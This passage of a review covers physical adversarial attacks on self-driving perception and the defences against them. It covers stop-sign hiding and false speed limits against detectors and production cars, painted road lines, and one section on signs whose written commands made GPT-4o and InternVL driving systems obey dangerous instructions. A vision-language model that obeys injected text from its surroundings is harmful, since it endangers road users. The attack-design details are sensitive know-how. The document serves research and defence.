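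Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, optimised a texture covering a whole object, partly so that its estimated depth would blend into the background. They tested it in simulation and on real stereo images. An earlier version of the paper reports that running the attack on a full perception system led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning. Such a texture might exploit repetition, a learned boundary or both, and testing it on a hand-designed matching algorithm would help to show which. If the algorithm also fails, the texture probably makes matching ambiguous. If only the network fails, it has probably learned a fragile rule.

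Such errors can be hard to measure. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports a road test in which a small vehicle drove towards two patches. The vehicle had no lidar to measure the true distance, so the researchers used estimated disparities as the reference. Any mistake in those estimates would carry over into the reported error.

The Florida team has also built defences for both kinds of system. For designed algorithms, it changed the software to detect repeated patterns and keep the algorithm from choosing a wrong match. For learned models, it altered the models instead of adding more examples of stripes to the training data.

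### Signs that a driving model obeys

Vision-language models have a different weakness because they can read text. Burbano and colleagues put signs with short written commands in front of several systems that use these models. One was the driving system DriveLM, which answers a series of questions about six camera views before choosing an action such as braking or turning left. They ran DriveLM with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weights InternVL2.5 8B.

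The attacker needs no access to the model's weights, but knows its task and standing instructions and can query it beforehand. Another language model proposes commands for the sign, and an automatic search selects the wording and colours that succeed most often over a set of images. An attack succeeds if the model chooses the action the attacker wanted. The researchers defined the model's normal decision as its most common answer over eleven runs without a sign.

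With GPT-4o, the signs succeeded in 81.8% of DriveLM tests, in which the researchers added the signs digitally to ordinary street photographs. They also printed signs and tested them on a small robot vehicle that faced another vehicle and should have stopped. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the attacker's choice. The DriveLM row uses images that were not used to design the signs.

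| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robot, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot, sign beside the route | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

The result for GPT-4o is strong and holds on new images. For InternVL on DriveLM, the result is much weaker, because the model already chose the attacker's action a third of the time without a sign, and the reported margins of error overlap. In the robot test, the comparison photographs contained no sign. A sign with neutral text would have separated the effect of the command from the effect of having any sign in view. GPT-4o is two years old, and none of the tested models was trained specifically for driving.

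In one robot test, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, but this one shows that the model's description of the scene still included the vehicle.

The model recognizes the same words on these signs that a person does, but it wrongly treats anyone's words as an instruction, even when following them is dangerous. This differs from an imperceptible change, which crosses a decision boundary by making the network misinterpret the image. Training a network to ignore faint pixel changes would not correct the model's mistake, and better text recognition may make it worse. Burbano and colleagues attribute the higher success rate on GPT-4o to its superior text recognition.

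A car can't ignore all text. Temporary signs and people directing traffic at roadworks give instructions it has to follow, and many of these instructions won't be on any map. The researchers argue that the system must judge whether an instruction fits the car's situation.

The two weaknesses can occur together. In one scene, GPT-4o ignored a sign telling it to proceed past pedestrians, but obeyed the same word when the researchers slightly changed the sign's colours. A person would read both signs the same way, so the colour change pushed the model across something like an ordinary decision boundary. When the aim was to make DriveLM proceed, signs with plain colours succeeded 66.2% of the time with GPT-4o, and signs with optimised colours succeeded 84.2% of the time. Across their tests, the researchers found that wording mattered more than appearance.

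They also claim that signs can exploit weaknesses that ordinary adversarial patches cannot, but their evidence is thin. In a simulated drone landing, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%. However, they tested the patches on a third model, LLaVA, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for the signs. Zeng's group caused SimLingo to fail in most scenes by making faint digital changes to its camera images, without adding any text. An ability to reason in words therefore does not seem to protect a driving model from older, text-free attacks.

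## Tests on complete driving systems and records from public roads

A car that misses a stop sign in one camera frame may detect it in the next and still have time to stop. An attack on the network therefore causes a driving error only if the network fails at the right moment and for long enough, and the rest of the car's software doesn't compensate. Most earlier tests of sign attacks measured only the network's output. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a complete driving program acts on that output.

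### When a missed sign becomes a missed stop

Wang's group tested three published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors, developed by teams led by Kevin Eykholt, Yue Zhao and Wei Jia. They printed full-size signs, stood them beside a road and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres to 4 metres. They ran the footage through four detectors and recorded how often each found the sign in nine distance ranges. They then simulated a car driving towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign at the rates they had measured for each distance. The rest of the driving program worked normally, with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo software and a speed controller from openpilot.

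The attacks made the detectors miss the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, averaged over the nine ranges. But the researchers report that no attack made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

Braking distance explains much of this. A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ stops after

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking hard at 6 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. At 30 mph, it can miss the sign at 40 and 30 metres and still stop in time if it detects the sign by 15 metres. Between 15 and 20 metres, the YOLOv3 detector still found Zhao's version of the sign in 90.4% of frames.

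The tracker also helps, because it starts to follow an object after a few detections in a row and drops it only after a longer run of misses. Apollo's settings require four detections to start and six misses to drop. If a detector misses 60% of frames at random, the chance that it misses any given six frames in a row is only about 5%. If it misses 9.6%, as with Zhao's sign near the braking point, the chance is below one in a million. One research tracker drops an object only after 40 misses, which takes two seconds at 20 frames a second. A car at 30 mph travels 27 metres in that time.

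The simulation probably overstates the tracker's performance because it treats each miss as independent. On a real road, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that defeats the detector in one frame will often defeat it in the next. Long runs of misses would then be more common than calculated.

The component-level success rates may also include misses that the attacks did not cause, because the detectors often missed distant, unaltered signs. The last column below averages the miss rates that Wang and colleagues measured for an unaltered sign over the same nine ranges.

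| Detector | Attack | Attacked sign missed (%) | Ordinary sign missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Eykholt | 71.2 | 66.4 |
| YOLOv3 | Zhao | 53.1 | 44.5 |
| YOLOv3 | Jia | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| YOLOv5 | Jia | 41.0 | 26.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Zhao | 5.2 | 0.0 |

The most successful attack thus added less than five percentage points to the failure rate caused by distance alone. YOLOv2 never detected even an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, and the average counts every frame beyond that distance as a success for the attacker. This way of counting accounts for much of the gap between component-level and system-level success in this study.

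The finding of no violations also covers only cases in which the car stopped reliably for an ordinary sign. The researchers' later results therefore leave out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. The finding depends on the car's settings as well. With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², a car needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph. Under these conditions, Jia's original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in two of ten runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in five of ten with those of Autoware, another open driving program. The paper gives no violation rate for an ordinary sign under gentle braking, so the attack may not have caused all of these violations.

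Attacks on pedestrian detection succeeded more often than attacks on stop-sign detection. In the same simulator, an existing attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt led to collisions with the wearer in an average of 47% of runs, without any redesign. Here too, the paper lacks a comparison with ordinary clothes.

### Aiming the attack at the braking point

The researchers then changed how an attacker designs the sign. Earlier attacks had trained their patterns on pictures of the sign at many sizes, all equally often, but an approaching car does not see all sizes equally often. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 76 centimetres wide grows from 19 to 38 pixels as the car covers the 20 metres between 40 and 20 metres away. It then grows from 38 to 76 pixels over only 10 metres. The camera therefore records a quarter as many frames for each pixel of growth in the second stretch. In general,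 the share of frames in which the sign has width $s$ follows

$$p(s) \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

The first change was to train on sizes in these proportions. The second was to leave out sizes that cannot affect the outcome because the car is either too close to stop or too far away to detect any sign. The table gives the resulting violation rates in per cent, with a dash for cases the researchers left out. The original attacks caused no violations in any of the six cases.

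| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt, YOLOv2 | 100 | – | – |
| Jia, YOLOv3 | 40 | 100 | – |
| Jia, YOLOv5 | 10 | 80 | 100 |

The average rise is around 70 percentage points. Neither change had much effect alone, with average violation rates of about 20% for the first and 28% for the second. The 10% rate in the table also required a penalty that made the pattern smoother.

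At 35 mph, YOLOv5 missed the new sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. It detected the sign in every frame between 5 and 10 metres, but by then the car could no longer stop in time. Neither a low attack success rate at close range nor a high average rate is therefore enough to determine whether the car will stop in time.

Wang and colleagues designed these signs with full knowledge of the detector, and only the simulated car drove past them. They call testing on commercial vehicles an important next step.

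### Hiding signs from commercial cars

Much of the same team took that step in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a paper for a 2025 security conference. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't identify the four, but list five models that include them: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars display stop signs and three display speed limits, which gave the team five functions to attack.

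The researchers could not inspect the models in these systems, so they designed adversarial signs to fool two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks also working on the systems. They made the signs with the attacks by Eykholt, Zhao and Jia. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions give 30 combinations, and the researchers tested each one three times by driving across the roof of a car park at 5 mph. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when it should have.

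The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked in all three runs of the other two. Both successes were against the stop-sign display of the same car, one with Eykholt's method and one with Zhao's. That car still recognised every attacked speed limit sign. Jia's method had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it fooled none of these four cars.

The overall success rate of 6.7% is well below the 51.6% average for transfer in the original papers, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker could do, because an attacker can choose the sign and the car. Someone with the vulnerable model could try all six stop signs in an afternoon and keep the two that worked. The important result for owners is that one function failed every time on that car and none did on the other three.

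Three runs are too few to rule out luck, since a sign that worked half the time would still fail in all three about one time in eight. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure includes all sales by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands. The test also checked only what the dashboard displayed, so it doesn't show whether any of these cars would have braked.

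### How a car remembers a sign

While investigating the cause of so many failures, Wang and colleagues found that some cars store a sign's position as well as its type. They parked each car, placed a sign in its view for one to three seconds, removed the sign and waited for up to a minute before driving past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars had stored the sign. In those that read speed limits, the new limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the empty spot. The one car that had stored a stop sign displayed it until the car had passed the spot.

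An ordinary tracker discards an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it. This makes it harder to hide a real sign, because the attack must prevent every detection on the approach, and easier to create a false one, because a single detection is enough.

Suppose a car has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches. If an attack hides the sign at chance $i$ with probability $h_i$, or creates a false sign with probability $a_i$, and the chances are independent, then

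$$P(\text{hidden throughout}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} h_i, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1 - a_i)$$

Wang and colleagues use a version of these formulas that accounts for the car's speed and works with measurements over distance ranges of any length. The table covers the simplest case, where the probability is the same at every moment.

| Detection moments | Hiding, 90% per moment | False sign, 10% per moment |
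|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each of 20 moments hides it at all 20 in about 12% of approaches, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. An attack with a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment succeeds at least once in about 88% of approaches. To hide a sign throughout half of all approaches, the attacker would need a success rate of nearly 97% at each moment.

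This calculation assumes that there are 20 moments and that they are independent. A car at 30 mph covers the last 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, so each of the 20 moments lasts about a ninth of a second. The researchers plot two to five moments, because they had shown only that one second of viewing is enough to store a sign, and the true minimum may be shorter. If all 20 moments always succeeded or failed together, the overall rates would stay at 90% and 10%. A real approach must lie somewhere between full independence and this complete dependence.

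The method cuts the apparent success of Eykholt's hiding attack from 57% to 6.6%, and that of Zhao's from 87% to 45%, when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. Zhao's attack for creating false signs, which looks much weaker when measured frame by frame, rises to 88%. Ranking attacks by their average success per frame can therefore reverse their true order.

Memory probably doesn't explain why most of the attacks on the car park roof failed, though. The car without it resisted all six stop signs, and the only car that was fooled did remember signs. A simpler explanation is that the attacks transferred badly to networks they weren't designed for. The slow speed must also have helped the cars, since covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but under 4 seconds at 30 mph. The researchers tried only hiding attacks on the four cars, so they didn't test the prediction that should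 worry a manufacturer most, that false signs are easy to create.

### A production sign reader on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tried to make a car read the wrong speed limit. They adapted the method that Sitawarin's group had used for printed signs, but kept the changes to shades of grey so that a person might take them for wear or sun damage.

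The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer to a commercial system, and printing hundreds of signs would have been expensive. So they first displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen and photographed them from several angles and distances. They kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of the views where it classified the original sign correctly. They then chose a smaller set of these by hand and printed it at full size.

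The researchers drove a production car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h for several laps of a closed track in Israel's Negev desert, and read its sign recogniser's output from the car's internal network. Around 40% of the signs fooled the recogniser, and those signs worked on almost every lap. Some made it freeze for about a minute. The researchers had not expected this, but counted it as a success.

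The 40% applies to signs that had already passed a severe selection, so it does not contradict the much lower rate on the car park roof. The researchers also treated missed signs differently. Morgulis and colleagues counted the attack as a failure when the 2019 car ignored a sign, reasoning that ignoring a suspicious sign is a valid response, whereas Wang and colleagues were trying to make the car miss the sign. The 2019 test shows that a determined attacker could mislead at least one production system at ordinary speeds. It does not show how the car would have responded, because the researchers recorded only what the recogniser read.

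A car's memory of earlier readings could also matter when it misreads a speed limit. The attack has to work in the last few metres if a later reading replaces an earlier one, or from far away if the car keeps its first reading. Nobody outside the manufacturers seems to know which rule a given car follows.

### Painted roads and self-correction

Steering works differently from sign reading, because the car acts on each new frame and so has a chance to correct an earlier error.

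Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on the road in the CARLA simulator and let two sensor-to-control networks drive over them. One network had learned by imitating human drivers and the other by trial and error. The researchers varied the position, angle and spacing of the lines, looking for the paint $\delta$ that gave the largest total steering output over the frames in which it was visible:

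$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{\tau} m\big(x_\tau(\delta)\big)$$

Here $x_\tau(\delta)$ is the camera frame at time $\tau$, and $m$ is the steering command, which is positive when steering right. They minimised the same sum to push the car left.

Right turns were by far the most vulnerable, while driving straight was fairly robust. At one right-hand corner, the imitation network normally gave a steering command of +0.58, but with two lines painted across the road it gave −0.18, close to the −0.24 it gave at an ordinary left-hand corner. When the researchers traced the network's strongest internal responses back to the image, they found that the paint had shifted their source from mainly the double yellow line in the middle of the road to the painted lines. The new pattern resembled the one the kerb produced at the left-hand corner.

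Boloor and colleagues suggest that the network mistook the lines for a kerb. This is plausible, though they examined only one frame of each kind. If they are right, the network had learned a reasonable cue, since a person would also steer away from a kerb, but applied it to marks that a human driver would dismiss as tyre tracks. This is a different fault from responding to faint pixel patterns.

The search for these lines was slow because every candidate needed its own simulated drive. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, replaced most of the drives with image editing. They recorded the camera's view of the unpainted road, calculated how a painted shape would look in each frame, and added it to the images. These steps were differentiable, so they could use gradients to adjust the size, angle and colour of up to five rectangles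 at once. The method needed 61 simulator runs for each stretch of road instead of 1,000.

A pattern designed for the car's normal path may stop working once the car has swerved and the viewing angle has changed. The researchers therefore also recorded drives in which they nudged the controls left or right, and looked for patterns that worked on both the normal and the nudged drives. They scored the results in penalty points, such as 2 for leaving the lane, 6 for hitting a vehicle and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. With five rectangles, including the nudged drives raised the average penalty from 4.17 to 6.65 points. The average distance from the normal path hardly changed, so a swerve that the car fails to correct can evidently do more harm without being much larger.

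Across 40 stretches of road, the average penalty with five rectangles was 4.9 points for driving straight, 6.7 for left turns and 9.0 for right turns. On straight roads, the penalty was much lower with simpler patterns, such as 2.3 points for a single black rectangle. The patterns were designed for a clear noon and lost some of their effect in other conditions, but the average was still 5.3 points in rain and 4.4 at sunset.

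Both papers tested small research networks that steered by camera alone, in a simulator with a much plainer road surface than real asphalt. Neither added an independent check such as the GPS rule that overrode some attacks on NEAT and TCP. The papers show that self-correction is not a dependable defence for such networks, but they don't give a crash rate for any car on sale.

### Lane-keeping on real hardware

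A car travelling at 100 km/h with 0.85 metres to spare on each side crosses the lane line in just under a second if it is pointing two degrees off course. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes earlier work by Takami Sato and co-workers in which patches on the road surface could make automated lane-centring systems leave the lane within a driver's reaction time. If so, a supervising driver cannot be the only safeguard.

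Researchers at Tencent studied a Tesla's lane detection in 2019. According to Morgulis and colleagues, they found that heavily blurring a lane marking could make the system miss it, and that stickers on the road could create a false lane, though they had not yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving. They also got the production car to act on an adversarial input by showing its camera a noise pattern on a screen, which set off the automatic wipers.

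Nguyen and colleagues ran their own tests on small research robots that followed a track by camera at 1 to 2 metres per second. They tested each attack in ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack. The table gives the average change in the steering command, on the robot's own scale, and the drop in frame rate.

| Condition | Change in steering | Loss of frame rate (%) |
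|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.018 | – |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.272 | 21.1 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.419 | 68.5 |
| Noise added to the camera image | 0.196 | 1.2 |
| Lane lines projected onto the track | 0.274 | none |
| Delayed frames | 0.067 | 75.4 |

The robot had to compute the gradient attacks on its own processor, and projected gradient descent slowed it severely. The slowdown probably did not cause the change in steering, because delaying the frames by a similar amount had a much smaller effect. The attack started from a random point within a limit of about 57 of the 256 brightness levels, and its ten steps could then move each value by only about 6 levels in total. Most of the perturbation was therefore random noise, so the result is weak evidence of how small a change in a harmful direction would be enough to alter the steering.

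The projected lane lines are the most realistic of these attacks because they need no access to the robot's software. They are also the least like an ordinary adversarial input, because a person looking at the camera image might also mistake the lines for real ones. The researchers measured the robot's steering commands but not its path, so they can't say how often it left the track.

### What records from public roads can reveal

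None of these experiments shows whether anyone has attacked a car this way on a public road. The relevant records are crash reports, regulators' investigations and incident databases, which are badly suited to answering that question.

Perception systems also fail without an attacker. Yang and colleagues cite fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber vehicles as evidence of weaknesses in ordinary conditions. In the Tesla case, the US National Transportation Safety Board said that Autopilot had steered the driver's car towards the same barrier before the crash that killed him. Such crashes show that a perception error can affect how a vehicle moves, but they are not evidence of attacks and should be counted separately.

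Attacks and ordinary failures are difficult to tell apart afterwards. A failure that recurs at one spot might suggest that somebody has altered the road there, but the Tesla case shows that an unaltered road can produce the same pattern. The physical evidence may be no clearer, because an attacker's changes can look accidental. The grey patches used by Morgulis and colleagues look like weathering, and the black lines used by Boloor and colleagues resemble tyre marks. An attacker can also remove a sticker before anyone inspects the sign.

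To confirm an attack, an investigator would want the camera frames from before the crash, the exact version of the network that the car was running, and the altered object itself. Running the network on the frames with and without the alteration would show whether the alteration caused the error. An investigator couldn't determine this from a report that gives only the car's speed, braking and point of impact. Proving malice would also require evidence such as a witness, a video or a confession.

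Many successful attacks would never enter a crash database. A car that runs a hidden stop sign at an empty junction hits nothing, and a driver who sees the wrong speed limit on the dashboard will probably blame the car. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 attacks did cause crashes, and that for each crash investigators had a 10% chance of recovering usable camera frames and a 50% chance of recognising the attack in them. They would confirm one case on average, with about a 36% chance of confirming none.

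A single well-documented case would prove that such attacks happen outside the laboratory, but it would not show how often they succeed, because nobody counts the altered signs that cars pass without trouble.

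## Trials of defences

An attack on a car may leave no usable trace, so manufacturers can't rely on catching attackers and have to make the car harder to fool. Some defences move the network's decision boundary away from ordinary pictures. Others clean the picture, raise an alarm or let another source of information overrule the network, without changing the boundary.

### Training on attacked pictures

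Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that still give a low average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every picture:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent. It repeats three steps for each small batch of pictures:

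1. It holds the weights fixed and takes several attack steps on each picture, staying within the allowed set $S$.
2. It calculates how the loss on the attacked pictures depends on the weights.
3. It changes the weights slightly to reduce that loss.

Adversarial training requires new attacks for every batch, because a change that caused an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so using ten attack steps per batch multiplies the total by roughly eleven. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation for adversarial training by 8% to 25% by starting with a period of ordinary training, which requires no attacks.

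Paiton's group found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from ordinary pictures and flattens it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones to measure how much this training reduces accuracy. The robust networks come from RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack. In the table, the two accuracy columns give percentages for the most robust network in each category. The last column gives the average accuracy lost on unchanged pictures, in percentage points, over all robust networks for which Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

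| Pictures and limit on the change | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6 | 75.28 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.13 | 44.78 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.80 | 62.12 | 8.52 |

CIFAR-100 has pictures as small as those in CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes, and both the accuracy lost and the damage from attacks are much greater there. On ImageNet, the attack still makes the best network misclassify about a fifth of the pictures it otherwise gets right, even though the limit on the attack is half the usual one.

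The losses in accuracy are estimates, because Bunzel took the accuracies of ordinary networks from published papers and software collections, where training methods differ. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks used extra training data. If their ordinary counterparts did not, the true loss is larger than estimated. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

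### Adversarial training for driving networks

A jointly trained driving network has several modules with different objectives, and an attack that raises one module's loss may do little harm to the planned path. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* adapts adversarial training to this problem. During training, the method perturbs both the camera images and the values passed between modules, choosing each perturbation to raise the modules' combined loss. Every 100 batches, it reweights the modules' losses so that no module improves at the expense of the others.

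The researchers applied this to UniAD and VAD, two networks that turn images from six cameras into a planned path. They started from networks already trained to drive, but one pass through the training data still took a day for UniAD on eight data-centre processors, so they stopped after three passes, when further gains had become small. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded human path over the next three seconds. The attacks changed each value by up to 0.2.

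| Training | UniAD, no attack | UniAD, gradient descent | UniAD, AutoAttack | VAD, no attack | VAD, gradient descent | VAD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.08 | 2.43 | 2.55 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
| Conventional adversarial | 1.46 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| Module-wise adversarial | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.24 |

For UniAD, module-wise training removed more than half of the extra error that the attacks had caused, but it added 0.20 metres of error on unattacked images. Averaged over a whole drive, it would reduce error only if an attacker altered more than about a fifth of the frames. A manufacturer might still use it when attacks are less frequent, since a rare large error can do more harm than many small ones.

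The defence seems to do VAD more harm than good. It reduced the error under AutoAttack by 0.11 metres but raised the error without an attack by 0.35 metres. The paper's text gives a reduction of 0.58 metres for VAD, which does not match these results. The defended VAD also planned better under gradient descent than with no attack, which means the attack failed to find a harmful direction. VAD's apparent robustness may therefore be due more to the weakness of the attack, which took only five steps, than to the defence.

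The researchers also perturbed one connection at a time during training. Perturbing the link between the module that tracks other road users and the one that predicts their movements protected the planned path most, and leaving that link out harmed it most. Engineers could therefore sensibly look for weaknesses in that link, at least in UniAD.

Chen and colleagues tried a form of adversarial training that needs less computation on the detector YOLOv8 and on Supercombo, openpilot's distance-estimating network. They retrained both on stored sets of attacked images instead of generating new attacks as the weights changed. With a mixture of four attacks in the training set, Supercombo's average distance error under Auto-PGD for cars within 20 metres fell from 34.45 to 5.84 metres. But the paper does not describe any new attacks generated against the retrained networks, so these results show improvement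 only on images like the stored ones.

Training on a single attack sometimes made a network perform worse on other inputs. After YOLOv8 was retrained on images with simulated stickers, the share of its reported stop signs that were real fell from 90% to 67% under the fast gradient sign method. When the only perturbation was random noise, the retrained Supercombo underestimated the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres away by an average of 43 metres. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training for short distances worsened estimates at long ones. However, the same network's average error at that distance was below 1.5 metres under three deliberate attacks, so the 43-metre figure may be a misprint.

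### Guarantees from random noise

Robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack can lower. A certified defence instead proves that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, whatever attack produces it. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and reports the most common answer. If $f$ is the original network, the smoothed classifier is

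$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. Suppose the network labels noisy copies of the stop sign picture "stop" with probability $p_A$, and each other label has probability at most $p_B$. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the picture shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$, which moves some copies out of the region that the network labels "stop".

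How many can leave depends on the shape of that region. In the worst case, its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to $\delta$, since the cloud then moves straight towards it. Along that one direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve, so the chance of "stop" falls at most to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the calculation. By the same argument, the chance of the runner-up rises at most to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. "Stop" must still win as long as the first number is larger than the second, which is true whenever $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than

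$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

If the noise has $\sigma = 0.25$, or about 64 brightness levels, and $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −2.33, so $R$ is about 0.58. A change of that length spread evenly over the 12,288 values of the stop sign picture alters each value by 1.3 brightness levels, so the guarantee falls well short of the usual limit of 8.

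More noise increases $\sigma$ but makes the sign harder to read, which brings $p_A$ and $p_B$ closer together. Yan and Yin's companion theorem states that for any change longer than $R$, some network with the same two probabilities would give a different answer. Proving a larger radius therefore requires more information about the network than these probabilities.

The probabilities are estimated from a limited number of noisy copies. If the network classified all 100,000 copies as "stop", we could say with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. At 20 camera frames a second, this would take two million runs of the network every second. Fewer copies are enough for a smaller radius or less confidence.

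The same reasoning applies to a steering command if the car uses the median command over the noisy copies. After a change of length $\sigma$ to the input, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original commands. If those percentiles are one degree left and two degrees right, no change of that length can make the car steer outside that range.

### Guarantees against stickers

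A sticker changes few pixels but can change each of them completely. On a stop sign that fills the picture, a square sticker 7 centimetres wide covers about 6 by 6 pixels. Turning them from black to white changes the picture by a length of 10.4, about 18 times the radius in the example. No practical number of noisy copies would raise the radius that far.

Patch certificates limit the area of the change instead of its length. One method runs a classifier separately on many narrow vertical strips of the picture and counts each result as a vote. The stop sign picture might have 64 strips, each 4 pixels wide and starting one pixel further right than the last, with the final ones wrapping around to the left edge. A sticker $m$ pixels wide can touch at most $m + s - 1$ strips of width $s$, and nothing printed on it can affect the votes from the other strips.

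A 6-pixel sticker can affect 9 strips. If "stop" wins 45 votes and the runner-up 12, the attacker can at worst move 9 votes to the runner-up, and "stop" still wins 36 to 21. Two of these stickers placed apart could affect 18 strips, and "stop" would then lose 27 to 30. The guarantee therefore depends on assumptions about the size and number of stickers, and the stop sign stickers that Eykholt's group used were spread over several places.

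A sticker covers the same fraction of the sign at every distance, so the calculation holds throughout the approach as long as the picture is cropped around the sign. But a detector has to find the sign before the picture can be cropped, and the certificate doesn't cover the detector. Because each strip shows only a sixteenth of the sign, the classifier will also make more mistakes on ordinary signs, and running it 64 times per sign takes computing power.

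### Attackers who know the defence

For defences without a proof, the result depends on how hard someone tried to break them. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. Suppose a car has a detector that gives each picture a suspicion score $D$ and raises an alarm above some threshold. An adaptive attacker looks for a change that fools the network and keeps the suspicion score low:

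$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y) - \lambda D(x+\delta)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm. If the defence is a filter, the attacker calculates the gradient through the filter and the network together. If the filter is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, much as designers of printed signs average over many views.

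An attack computed for the unprotected network and then passed through the defence shows only whether the defence stops an attacker who doesn't know about it. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that a retest of more than 50 published defences with AutoAttack found that their robustness had been overstated, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so an attack designed for a particular defence might lower that defence's measured robustness further.

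An ordinary white-box attack is already adaptive against adversarial training, because the whole defence is in the weights that the attacker uses. The module-wise trial added three attacks that also changed the values passing between modules. One was designed to raise the combined loss, another the loss of each module in turn, and the third only the planning loss. The defence reduced the error under all three, but least when the attack targeted each module in turn. These attacks assume much more access than a roadside attacker has, though each ran for only five steps.

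### Filtering the camera image

A filter is meant to move an attacked image back to the correct side of the network's decision boundary without changing the boundary itself. Chen and colleagues tested several filters on Supercombo. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which smooths out isolated changes. Another filter reduces the number of brightness levels, and a third randomly resizes and pads the image or adds noise. They also rebuilt the image with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in steps.

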